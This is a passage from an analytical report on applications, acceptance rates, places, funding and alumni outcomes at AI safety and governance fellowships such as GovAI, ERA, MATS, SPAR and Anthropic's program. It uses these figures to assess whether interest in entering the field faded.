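MATS mostly attracts people who want to do technical research. Those more interested in law, policy or international relations can apply to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. GovAI's fellows spend three months on a research project they choose, with a supervisor, seminars and a stipend. The fellowship took place in Oxford until GovAI moved to London in 2025, and that autumn it added a version in Washington, DC.

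GovAI received 670 applications in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. These numbers alone do not settle whether interest faded. GovAI's applications rose more than 14-fold between 2023 and 2024, while applications to MATS, in a neighboring field, only a little more than doubled, and interest in the two fields is unlikely to have diverged so much in a single year.

### Acceptance rates

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the first two application figures and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) the third. Dividing the number of fellows by the number of applications gives a rough acceptance rate:

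| Year | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% | 222 |

The true rates were probably a little higher, since some people turn down offers.

GovAI's annual report gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 81 in the main text and 74 in the director's opening note. The higher figure fits the rest of the report better. GovAI reports a 125% increase from 36 fellows, which gives 81, and says the 100 or so fellows planned for 2026 would be an increase of nearly 25%, which also fits 81. The 74 might leave out people who took part on special terms, or it might be an earlier count. Using it would lower the acceptance rate to 0.41%, which makes no real difference.

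Getting into GovAI became about ten times as hard in 2024 and then slightly easier in 2025. The acceptance rate rose in 2025 because the number of places grew by 125% while applications grew by 86%, so the rise is not a sign of fading interest.

GovAI's 2025 acceptance rate was about a fifteenth of MATS's 6.7% that summer. Far more of GovAI's applicants probably had little chance of getting in, since its places are surely not fifteen times as desirable. The mentors' questions deter many people from applying to MATS, whereas GovAI doesn't require a degree and takes applicants from many disciplines.

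GovAI's applications were already growing quickly before 2023. In the 2024 report, the director wrote that they had grown more than 100-fold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 applications around 2021. They would then have risen about sevenfold in the two years to 2023, or 2.6-fold a year, which is much slower than the growth that followed.

### When people applied

GovAI's winter fellows start in January but apply the previous summer, and its summer fellows apply around New Year. A total for "2024" could therefore cover everyone who applied to start in 2024 or everyone who applied during 2024, and these are different groups of people. The table lists the rounds with known or approximate deadlines:

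| Round | Applications closed | Whom GovAI invited | Stipend and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 15 January 2023 | Early-career researchers | Living costs, Oxford |
| Summer 2024 | around New Year 2024 | Early-career people and others new to the field | £9,000, Oxford |
| Winter 2025 | 11 August 2024 | Early-career people and established professionals new to the field | £9,000, Oxford |
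| Summer 2025 | 5 January 2025 | Same as winter 2025 | £11,000, London |
| Washington 2025 | spring 2025 | Early- and mid-career professionals with the right to work in the US | $18,000, Washington |
| Winter 2026 | 13 July 2025 | Same as winter 2025 | £11,000, London |

There were also winter rounds for 2023 and 2024. If they followed the later rounds' calendar, people applied in mid-2022 and mid-2023.

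If GovAI counts by start date, the 670 people applied before GPT-4 came out, some of them before ChatGPT. The 9,700 would have applied between mid-2023 and New Year 2024, when AI risk was in the news almost constantly, so the jump from 670 to 9,700 would show the effect of the attention peak. The 18,000 would have applied between August 2024 and spring 2025, when public concern was near its lowest.

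If GovAI counts by application date instead, the 670 applicants include everyone who applied in the middle of 2023, when attention was highest. Applications jumped later, in the rounds that closed around New Year 2024 and in August 2024. The 18,000 applied between January and July 2025.

The MATS figures make the second reading more plausible, because MATS applications did not jump until after November 2023. It would be odd if GovAI applications had surged while MATS applications stayed flat. On this reading, aspiring governance researchers also took many months to respond to the peak.

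On either reading, the 18,000 include the round that closed on January 5, 2025, a few weeks after the low in public concern. That round may have drawn fewer applications than the others, which a yearly total would not show. But there is no sign that the low in concern reduced applications to GovAI over the year.

### What could explain a 14-fold rise

GovAI took the jump as evidence of growing interest in the field. It also noticed more mid- and late-career people trying to move into AI governance from neighboring fields.

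There were good reasons for interest in governance to grow faster than interest in technical research. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists several from that year, including the British safety summit, an American executive order on AI and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. GovAI also saw more job openings in AI governance than ever before. A lawyer or civil servant who had never considered a career in AI could now see where one might lead.

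Even so, if applications to GovAI had grown at the same rate as applications to MATS between 2023 and 2024, there would have been about 1,550. If the growth factor had been three times as large, there would have been about 4,700, still less than half the actual number. Something else probably brought in thousands of the applications behind the 14-fold increase.

An easier application process doesn't seem to explain the growth in applications. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, applicants submitted written answers, and the better ones went on to a paid work test and then an interview. The steps were the same in the next two rounds. GovAI may have changed the written questions, but it made no visible change like the one MATS made in 2026.

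GovAI broadened its invitation between 2023 and 2024. In January 2023, it was looking for "early-career researchers". A year later it also welcomed anyone new to the field, and by August 2024 the announcement mentioned established professionals. This may be why GovAI saw more applicants from later career stages, so the increase is weaker evidence that the mix of interested people changed on its own. But if GovAI counts by start date, the 9,700 applicants had applied before the announcement mentioned established professionals, and GovAI may have changed the wording because such people were already applying. GovAI has not published the share of applicants at each career stage, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from later-career applicants.

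Wider publicity is the most likely reason for the thousands of extra applications. GovAI advertised the summer 2023 round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers often already know about AI risk. By August 2024, websites that list all kinds of opportunities were also advertising the fellowship. Ogar (2024) described it in *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)* on Opportunity Desk, which also lists essay competitions and veterinary scholarships. Opportunities for Youth's *Winter Fellowship 2025* (2024) and NGOBOX (2024) listed the same round.

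Such listings can reach many people. Opportunity Desk now has over 100,000 email subscribers. If one in a hundred of them had applied to GovAI, that would have been 1,000 applications, about 50% more than GovAI received in total in 2023. The Opportunity Desk post appeared only six days before the deadline, but many people apply at the last minute.

The fellowship also looks attractive to people who have never worried about AI. GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world, sponsors visas, pays for travel and requires no particular degree. For the following round, Opportunities Corners advertised the funding in its headline, *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2025 in London (Fully Funded)*. For a recent graduate in a country with few research jobs, three paid months in London might be reason enough to spend an afternoon applying, whatever the subject.

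Paid, international fellowships outside AI safety can also attract thousands of applications, so high numbers are not in themselves a sign of concern about AI risk. INSAIT, a computer science institute in Bulgaria, runs a summer research program for undergraduates. According to INSAIT (2025), over 4,000 people from more than 150 countries applied for ten places in 2025, a record for the program, which was in its third year. The acceptance rate was at most 0.25%, lower than GovAI's. Some of those students may care about AI safety, but the program doesn't select for it.

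This doesn't prove that general listings caused the jump. Such sites may have carried earlier GovAI rounds too, and if GovAI counts by start date, the August 2024 listings came too late to affect the 9,700. Still, publicity among people with little previous interest would explain both the size of the jump and the very low acceptance rate, while growing interest would explain only part of the jump and not the acceptance rate. The number of serious applicants most likely rose as well, perhaps by as much as at MATS, but we can't determine the increase from the totals.

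A later change to the process fits this explanation. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, selected applicants in the round that closed in July 2025 took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes before the paid work test. Since each work test costs GovAI money, a cheap filter before it makes sense if too many candidates remain after the written submissions. The new assessment comes after the written submission, so it should not have lowered the number of applications much.

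### A third group of fellows in 2025

The rise from 9,700 to 18,000 applications is easier to interpret because the publicity and the invitation changed less. The main change was that GovAI took in three groups of fellows in 2025, up from two in 2024. Each group had its own application round, and rejected applicants could apply again in the next.

If each yearly total counted only applications for that year's groups, the average per group rose 24%, from 4,850 to 6,000, while the yearly total rose 86%. Most of the growth in 2025 would then have come from running an extra group.

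The average probably understates growth in the two British rounds, because the Washington round drew on a smaller pool. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* limited that round to people who already had the right to work in the US, which ruled out most readers of the international scholarship sites. If the Washington round drew 3,000 applications, for example, the two British rounds averaged 7,500, or 55% more than in 2024. The British rounds would have shrunk only if Washington drew more than 8,300 applications, which seems unlikely.

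GovAI raised the British stipend from £9,000 to £11,000 for summer 2025 and moved the fellowship to London. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2025*, GovAI could also make special arrangements for outstanding senior candidates who would find it hard to spend three months there. These changes make the fellowship more appealing without making anyone more worried about AI, so even the 24% isn't a clean measure of interest.

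Counting by application date usually gives the same result, since two rounds closed in 2024 and three in 2025. This assumes that the summer 2024 round closed in January, which it probably did, since the neighboring summer rounds all did. If it closed in December 2023 instead, the 9,700 came mainly from a single round, and the average per round fell by 38% in 2025. GovAI could rule this out by publishing the number of applications for each round.

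The total for 2026 will be even harder to compare. GovAI added an applied track to its London summer program for people with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising. The deadline was January 4, and the stipend rose again, to £12,000 (Ogar, 2026, *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*). Applications for the Washington program closed separately on March 1 (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*). These additions alone could raise the 2026 total.

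### The ERA fellowship in Cambridge

ERA, originally the Existential Risk Alliance, runs a fellowship in Cambridge that covers both technical research and governance and is about the same size as one GovAI group. It accepted 31 people from 631 applications (5%) in summer 2023, according to its *Hiring Retrospective* (2023). ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but took more because the applications were so good.

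Those 631 applications came from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. Fewer than half were for AI, with 167 for AI governance and 127 for technical AI safety. The others were mostly for climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. ERA later narrowed the fellowship to AI, partly because its AI alumni had done especially well and Cambridge had many people who could mentor AI fellows.

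The only figure for a later round is secondhand. In a comment on ERA's (2025) announcement of its winter 2026 fellowship, a rejected applicant wrote that there had "apparently" been over 3,000 applications for 30 places. The applicant didn't give a source, and ERA's own pages don't confirm the number, but it isn't implausible. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, about the top 20% of applicants for the following winter will get a first interview. At that rate, 3,000 applications would lead to 600 interviews. That is a lot for a small organization, but the rejected applicant's interview was a recorded video, which staff can review much faster than they can hold a live interview.

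If the figure of 3,000 is right, applications rose between fivefold and tenfold in about two and a half years, and the acceptance rate fell from 5% to 1%. The increase is about fivefold measured against all 631 applications in 2023, and about tenfold measured against the 294 that concerned AI. The true increase should lie between the two, because some people who applied to work on climate change or nuclear weapons in 2023 might have chosen AI if it had been the only option.

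Publicity may again be part of the reason. In 2023, most of ERA's applicants heard about the program through personal connections or effective altruism groups, although ERA had tried hard to promote it. By 2025, Opportunities Corners' *Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2026 in UK (Fully Funded)* (2025) was advertising the fellowship to people from any country and a wide range of subjects.

A shorter form could also have increased applications, but it is hard to tell whether the form got shorter. ERA now tells applicants that the first stage should take about two hours. In 2023 it asked them to spend no more than two hours, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and at least one had spent 20. The new estimate may also be too low. If so, an ERA application still takes real effort, and 3,000 of them would be more impressive than 3,000 applications to a program with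 a quick form.

### Which application figures are comparable

Programs choose which figures to publish. GovAI's figures come from annual reports that thank its donors and, in 2024, invited readers to donate. A fellowship whose applications had fallen by half would have less reason to mention it. Published application figures therefore probably make the field as a whole look somewhat healthier than it is.

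The table compares GovAI and ERA with MATS and ARENA. Growth looks slower when the rounds being compared are more alike: 24% for GovAI's average per group, 48% between the last two MATS winter rounds, and 12% over eight months for ARENA. These comparisons suggest that applications were growing by tens of percent a year in 2025, much less than the largest headline figures.

| Program | Applications | What the figures count | Comparable over time? |
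|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, yearly total | 670 (2023); 9,700 (2024); 18,000 (2025) | All rounds in a year; repeat applicants probably count more than once | No: wider invitation and probably wider publicity after 2023, and an extra round in 2025 |
| GovAI, average per group of fellows | 335 (2023); 4,850 (2024); 6,000 (2025) | Yearly total divided by the number of groups | Roughly, but only between 2024 and 2025 |
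| ERA | 631, of which 294 for AI (2023); over 3,000 (winter 2026) | Applications in one round; the later figure is an applicant's report | No: different scope, season and publicity |
| MATS, winter | 429 (2023–24); 878 (2024–25); 1,296 (2026) | Applicants in the first round, completed applications in the others | Yes for the last two rounds, less so for the first |
| MATS, summer | 461 (2023); 1,184 (2024); 1,454 (2025); 2,210 (2026) | Applicants in 2023, completed applications afterwards | Partly: the 2024 window was longer, and the 2026 figure counts a much shorter form |
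| ARENA | about 330, 280 and 370 (February, June and October 2025) | Applications in each round | Yes, but all within one year |

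## Places, mentors and money

To offer a place, a program needs someone to supervise the fellow, money for the stipend and other costs, and usually a desk. Established researchers and funders provide most of this, so cohort size mainly reflects their decisions.

### How a program sets the size of a cohort

For MATS's winter 2024–25 program, 87 prospective mentors wanted to supervise a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. Twelve advisors from research nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally took everyone rated 7 or higher, then some of those between 5 and 7 to cover more kinds of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to get about 80 fellows. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors, brought in more from a waiting list, and finished with 77 fellows.

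MATS set a target cohort size first, then picked mentors to fit it. Mentors had requested 223 fellows in total, so MATS could probably have run a cohort of 150 by accepting lower-rated mentors. Three places stayed empty because MATS had trouble adding mentors late in the process, not because it lacked applicants. It had received 878 applications.

An extra place needs both funding and a mentor who wants another fellow. Mentors choose by their own criteria, and MATS staff have said that mentors only occasionally compete for the same people, so an extra place doesn't simply go to the next applicant on a list.

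### What a place costs

In 2023, MATS estimated that one fellow cost about $35,000, so a cohort of 60 cost about $2.1 million. It was raising money for stipends, housing, office rent, food, computing, travel and staff.

A program's spending per fellow also affects how many it can take. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, following feedback from former fellows. The same stipend budget could then pay for a third more people.

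Costs have since gone up. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or up to $30,000 over ten weeks. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical fellows to as much as $16,000 a month, or up to about $62,000 over 12 weeks. Neither total includes housing, meals, travel or the office. The computing budgets are upper limits, though. In a January 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's Ryan Kidd said that most fellows spent far less than the $12,000 that MATS then allowed.

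Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, runs a more expensive fellowship. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that each fellow gets a stipend of $3,850 a week and $15,000 a month for computing, a total of about $125,000 over four months.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), one of the cheaper programs, matches newcomers with mentors for three-month projects. Participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week and get no stipend, so SPAR can add a place at little cost if it can find a mentor.

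### Growth in places since 2023

MATS has roughly doubled the size of its cohorts since summer 2023, when it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. The summer 2024 figures in the table come from MATS's profile of the researcher Guang-Yuan Hao, which also describes the cohort. The rounded figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's analysis of its selection process.

| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
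|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | about 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The first open program, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows. The cohort shrank once, in the winter of 2024–25, when public concern about AI was near its lowest level. But the program received more than ten applications for each place, so the smaller cohort doesn't show that newcomers had lost interest.

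Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of MATS mentors grew almost sevenfold while the number of fellows only doubled, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from four to just over one. If MATS had been short of mentors, we would expect each mentor to have taken as many fellows as they could handle. MATS may have become more willing to let several mentors share a group of fellows, which would lower the average without anyone supervising less. Even so, by 2026 MATS was probably limited more by money, office space and staff than by the number of willing mentors. The many fellows who stay on for the extension also need funding.

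MATS added its autumn program to expand capacity. Running three cohorts a year instead of two provides 50% more places, even if cohorts stop growing.

Other programs grew faster from a smaller base. Pivotal, another research fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and, according to its next call for applications, over 80 that fall. It expected to accept more than 200 people for the fall round, and Kidd later put the number at about 300. For spring 2026, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Some of the last increase came from SPAR widening its scope to biosecurity and to any project meant to help the arrival of very powerful AI go well.

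Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its first announcement asked for applications by January 2025 and said later cohorts were possible. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows had taken part by autumn 2026, when it was running several cohorts a year. Some of the newer places are outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in machine-learning performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

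OpenAI now has a safety fellowship too, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists among the most competitive technical programs. In spring 2026, organizers in the field counted about 20 research fellowships and expected them to take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. That total presumably includes both part-time volunteers and full-time paid fellows, so not all of these places are comparable to those at MATS.

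Funders can slow this growth or speed it up. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 for office space and operations so that a MATS cohort could continue its work in London. Kidd complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations. He mentioned an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement because it would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd runs a program that depends on grants, a conflict of interest he acknowledged. But if he is right, there were fewer places in 2023 than the number of good applicants justified, and some of the later growth came from funders easing their restraint.

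Programs filled several times as many places in 2026 as in 2023, so there must have been at least enough acceptable candidates to fill them. If interest among newcomers had collapsed, the new places would have stayed empty or gone to much weaker applicants. The growth in places therefore sets a minimum for interest, but it can't show whether interest was rising or falling above that minimum.

### Mentors who want to take part

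Researchers who offer to mentor are also volunteering for extra work, so their numbers are a separate source of evidence. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote in a comment that mentors were scarce. By the winter of 2024–25, MATS had 87 potential mentors to choose from, and 115 people applied to mentor the following summer.

Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year, but in the January 2026 interview he guessed about 1.5-fold. The two rates can be roughly compared using the share of mentor applicants MATS accepted for winter 2026, which was 27%. If applications had grown 2.2-fold from 87 in a year, there would have been about 190, and MATS would have accepted about 52 mentors, close to the 57 it had in summer 2025. Growth of 1.5-fold would imply about 130 applications and only 35 mentors. The faster rate is therefore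 more plausible for 2025, unless MATS cut its number of mentors sharply that winter. The slower rate may cover a different period or be a guess about the future.

The 27% and the 100% that Kidd reported for summer 2022 probably describe different selection processes. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which organized MATS in 2022, had already named six mentors when it invited newcomers to apply. It most likely approached researchers it wanted, in which case nearly everyone who agreed would have been accepted. MATS later took applications from mentors, and in January 2026 Kidd said it had only just held its first open round. A more open process would bring in more applicants, and weaker ones, even if researchers were no keener to mentor.

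The acceptance rate also fell unevenly. It rose from about 44% in the winter of 2024–25 to 50% the following summer, and most of the remaining drop came in a single round.

Mentors also have practical reasons to apply. MATS tells donors that fellows make good research assistants and future hires. SPAR promises mentors more research output and a chance to practice managing people. A bigger field also has more people able to supervise, so mentor applications can rise even if the average researcher is no more eager to mentor than before.

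Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with people inside the field getting used to AI releases and drifting away. SPAR's project count may be the best evidence, because SPAR doesn't pay stipends, so a tight budget is less likely to limit how many mentors it can use. The project count rose from 46 to over 80 within a year, before SPAR added biosecurity.

Mentor numbers are weaker evidence about people outside the field, and they respond slowly because a newcomer usually needs several years to become a supervisor, though in a young field it can happen quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who works at the research organization Apollo, was one of the advisors who helped MATS choose its mentors for winter 2024–25. Some of the mentors applying in 2026 may have entered the field around the attention peak.

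### Has it become harder to get in?

An organizer at Pivotal has guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs stayed roughly constant over about two years because capacity grew along with interest. The organizer thought the best applicants became more exceptional, but the last person admitted was about as strong as before. As an example, the organizer cited Pivotal's growth from 15 to 38 places. This shows that capacity grew, but Pivotal's acceptance rate would have stayed the same only if applications had also grown about two and a half times.

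MATS's acceptance rate fell steeply after 2023, which seems to contradict this, but most of the fall happened in the first year. By summer 2024, MATS had places for only about 7.6% of those who completed applications, not much above the following year's share. In summer 2026, it made offers to 5.7% of applicants, despite the easier application form. GovAI's acceptance rate rose slightly in 2025. The organizer's guess therefore fits 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but not the earlier jump in applications.

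A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean stronger fellows. Kidd has argued that MATS's standards rose, citing better mentor ratings, better coding scores and better jobs after the program. One critic replied that ratings could have risen because more mentors now want machine-learning skill above all, and MATS has become good at finding it. The critic also thought that a prestigious program with a falling acceptance rate would attract people who cared little about AI risk. Better ratings won't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree partly about what mentors should look for.

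### Programs that closed or nearly closed

The programs that survived have the best records. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program that began in 2018, nearly shut down. Its research leads propose their own projects and recruit newcomers to work on them, so the camp doesn't depend on well-known mentors.

AI Safety Camp had received grant money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to its appeal to donors, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to give money back. In June 2023 they stopped paying three staff members. One left, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers.

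In January 2024, AI Safety Camp reported 130 participants on 26 projects, its biggest edition in some time. A commenter had counted 52 participants in the previous edition. By that count the camp had more than doubled its intake, but its organizers had run out of savings and needed $28,000 to keep even a minimal version going. The money trouble came in 2023, when AI risk was getting more public attention than ever before.

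Supporters and critics disagreed about why large funders had stayed away. One critic thought there was a more than 30% chance that they had a good reason, arguing that MATS now attracted stronger people and that recent camps had published little. Linda Linsefors, who helped run the camp, answered that it deliberately set a lower bar to find people MATS missed, some of whom later got into MATS. A donor who had been a participant thought the grantmakers were simply not very good at their job. The camp commissioned an assessment, which preliminarily estimated the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new safety researcher. MATS's $35,000 isn't directly comparable because it is the cost per fellow, whether or not they go on to work in safety.

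AI Safety Camp did survive. It held a tenth edition, then asked for money for an eleventh in *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025). Linsefors calculated that stipends would make up 76% of the cost of a fully funded camp, so the organizers could save most of the money by not paying participants. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a $200,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including matching funds. That would have paid for about six fellows at MATS's 2023 costs.

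Other programs have stopped and started. Commenters on the camp's appeal in early 2024 mentioned Astra, a full-time fellowship, as an alternative. Two years later, Kidd thought it was "running again". In spring 2026, organizers planning a residency for people who want to manage projects or build organizations wrote that some older routes into such work had disappeared.

Gaps like these can raise the application counts of the programs that remain. If Astra doesn't run for a year, people who would have applied there may apply to MATS instead. If AI Safety Camp had closed, many of its 130 participants would have looked for another program. MATS or SPAR would then have received more applications even though the number of people trying to enter the field had not changed.

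## Moves into safety jobs and the size of the field

Job figures lag behind interest and depend on employers' budgets. But they can show whether people who said they wanted to work on AI safety went on to do it, which application counts can't.

### Where participants went

Four organizations have published the share of past participants who moved into the field. Each had its own idea of what counts:

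| Participants | Date and method | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course: everyone accepted | Early 2024; online profiles and a survey | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | 5% before, 37% after |
| MATS's first four programs, to summer 2023 | Early to mid-2024; survey with a 46% response rate | Jobs and internships in alignment or control | 49% |
| The same MATS alumni | The same survey | The same, plus independent alignment research | 78% |
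| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 2025; no published method | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
| GovAI fellows, a year after the fellowship | 2025 annual report; no published response rate | Longer-term roles in AI governance | about 60% |
| Anthropic's first cohort | Anthropic's own hiring | Full-time jobs at Anthropic | over 40% |

BlueDot's staff searched LinkedIn and personal websites for all 342 people they had accepted, so the figures include people who ignored the survey. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 at acceptance to 123 two years later. However, staff had to judge from web pages whether someone's work had a safety motive, and they were collecting evidence of their own course's impact.

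BlueDot credits the course with about 20 of the 105. When they applied, these 20 had shown no interest in a safety career and had other plans or none. The rest already hoped to work in the field, and BlueDot says only that the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. Even the credit for the 20 is uncertain, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the application and the follow-up. Someone with no career plan in January 2022 might have turned to AI safety in spring 2023 without taking any course.

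All 342 people applied before ChatGPT was released, so their careers can't show what happened to those who became interested during the attention peak. But early interest could survive a lot of repeated exposure. These people had followed AI with its risks in mind through every major release of 2022 and 2023, and over a third of them were working on those risks at the end.

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. This doesn't show that results have worsened since 2022, because the new figure covers six months rather than two years. It also excludes dropouts and may include jobs in biosecurity.

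Fewer than half of MATS alumni answered its 2024 survey, so the share doing alignment work is uncertain. The 72 who answered were 46% of alumni, which implies about 157 in total. About 56 of the 72 were doing some kind of alignment work. The share among all alumni was therefore between about 36%, if none of the other 85 were doing such work, and 90%, if all of them were.

The 78% also includes independent researchers, who made up 29% of respondents. Independent research can be a career or something people do until they find a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful. Jobs and internships alone accounted for 49% of respondents and at least 22% of all alumni.

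A year later, MATS said in a call for applications that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. It said that more than 200 of them worked at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and that 10% had co-founded safety or security start-ups. MATS did not explain how it calculated the 80%. In 2024 it had said that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that search, it avoids the survey's problem of missing answers, but including security makes the category broader. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave the same 80% for "alumni" without the cut-off date.

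Some alumni go into "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 survey, about 35 alumni worked in safety for each one in capabilities. In MATS's longer-running career data, the ratio is only eight to one. The difference may be because alumni in capabilities work were less willing to answer a survey from a safety program, or because some alumni moved into capabilities later. If 80% of alumni work in safety and the ratio is eight to one, about 10% work in capabilities.

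MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and broke down the answers of 106 people by cohort. Problems with the breakdown keep it from showing whether later fellows were more likely to leave. It implies that 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organizations and 81% at leading AI companies, so most people must appear in both categories. MATS's written summary of the same survey gives the share at safety nonprofits and companies as 50% to 80% or more. Almost a third of the 106 had taken part in the summer 2025 program, which had only just ended. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

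GovAI used a stricter test for its 60% than MATS did for its 80%. It counted only fellows who had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others were studying, in temporary roles or working in other fields, and GovAI counts the rest of AI safety among those other fields. The share working in AI safety as this report defines it must therefore be at least 60%, and some of the students may join later.

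Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, so its figure is also a minimum. The first cohort had only 10 to 15 people, so "over 40%" means about five to seven hires. Anthropic now reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work full-time on safety. If 150 of its more than 200 fellows have finished, that is over 50 people. The share fell slightly while the number hired rose several times over.

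Adding up the programs' results would count some people twice, because someone who goes from ERA to MATS to a job can count as a success for both programs. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, 72 of them afterwards. ERA's alumni were the most likely to go on to another program, at 20%, compared with 7% for MATS.

These figures don't show what participants would have done without the programs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs by an evaluation expert new to the field, argued that funders were paying for training at this scale without knowing whether it worked. That is a serious problem for funders, but it matters less for the question of fading interest, because a person who takes a safety job has entered the field regardless of what persuaded them.

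If interest had faded among people already in the pipeline, more fellows should have moved into other work. The MATS figures show no sign of this. 78% of fellows were in the field in 2024 and 80% in 2025, although the two figures differ in method. Both cover people who trained before 2025. Nobody has published reliable outcomes for those who trained in 2025, after public concern had reached its low.

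### Fewer openings per applicant

Ryan Kidd of MATS has estimated that "deployed" research talent, meaning researchers working in the field, grows 1.25-fold a year. He compared this with the 1.8-fold annual growth in fellowship applications.

The gap between the two growth rates is real, even though one describes a stock (researchers) and the other a flow (applications). Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and grows by 25% a year. It adds 250 people in the first year and about 310 in the second, so the number it adds also grows by 25% a year. If applications grow by 80% a year, the number of new positions per application falls by about 30% a year. After three years, there are only about a third as many new positions per application as at the start.

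MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what was holding back hiring. The main answer was a shortage of senior people. Each experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so many organizations hire only people who can work almost independently from the start, even when they have money for more staff. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people but couldn't get internal approval for more positions.

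Because a bad hire takes up so much supervision, employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. This helps explain how most MATS alumni find work in a field that is hard for juniors to enter. Fellows leave the program with a reference from a known researcher, which equally able applicants whom MATS rejected don't get.

AI tools may be making it harder for juniors to get safety jobs. Interviewees found that senior engineers got more out of coding agents because they could recognize badly designed code, while juniors tended to accept it. Within two to five years, the interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgment about which research to pursue. Employers also wanted people who could manage projects or explain technical work to governments. GovAI also reports demand for operations,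 communications and program staff.

These were impressions from interviews, and few of them dealt with governance jobs. MATS also tries to persuade funders that supervised fellowships are valuable, a view the interviews support. Still, the finding that newcomers struggle to get hired isn't flattering to a program that trains them.

Employers are short of candidates with years of experience, but not of juniors. Experienced candidates would have had to start around 2020 or earlier, when the field was very small. The shortage therefore reflects how few people entered before the attention peak, and is weak evidence that fewer people want to enter now.

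The number of fellowship places also looks large compared with the number of jobs. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. If that number grows by 25% a year, the field adds 500 to 750 people a year, far fewer than the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026. Some fellows will do a second fellowship or return to their degrees, and people who leave the field open up jobs for others. Even so, the field would have to grow much faster than 25% a year for 80% of all fellows to find safety jobs soon, so MATS's success rate probably doesn't apply to most of the newer places.

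### Two counts of the workforce

Much therefore depends on how big the field is and how fast it is growing. Stephen McAleese has tried to count it twice.

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from 2022, estimated that work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI employed about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical roles and 100 in non-technical roles, which include policy and governance. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. To reach these totals, McAleese listed organizations and estimated their safety staff from web pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with people who worked there. He then added about 80 people from outside these organizations, including academics, independent researchers and participants in programs such as MATS.

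In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese again estimated the size of the field, this time at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. He looked for organizations using Google Search, Gemini Deep Research (an AI research tool) and data from Kidd, then visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

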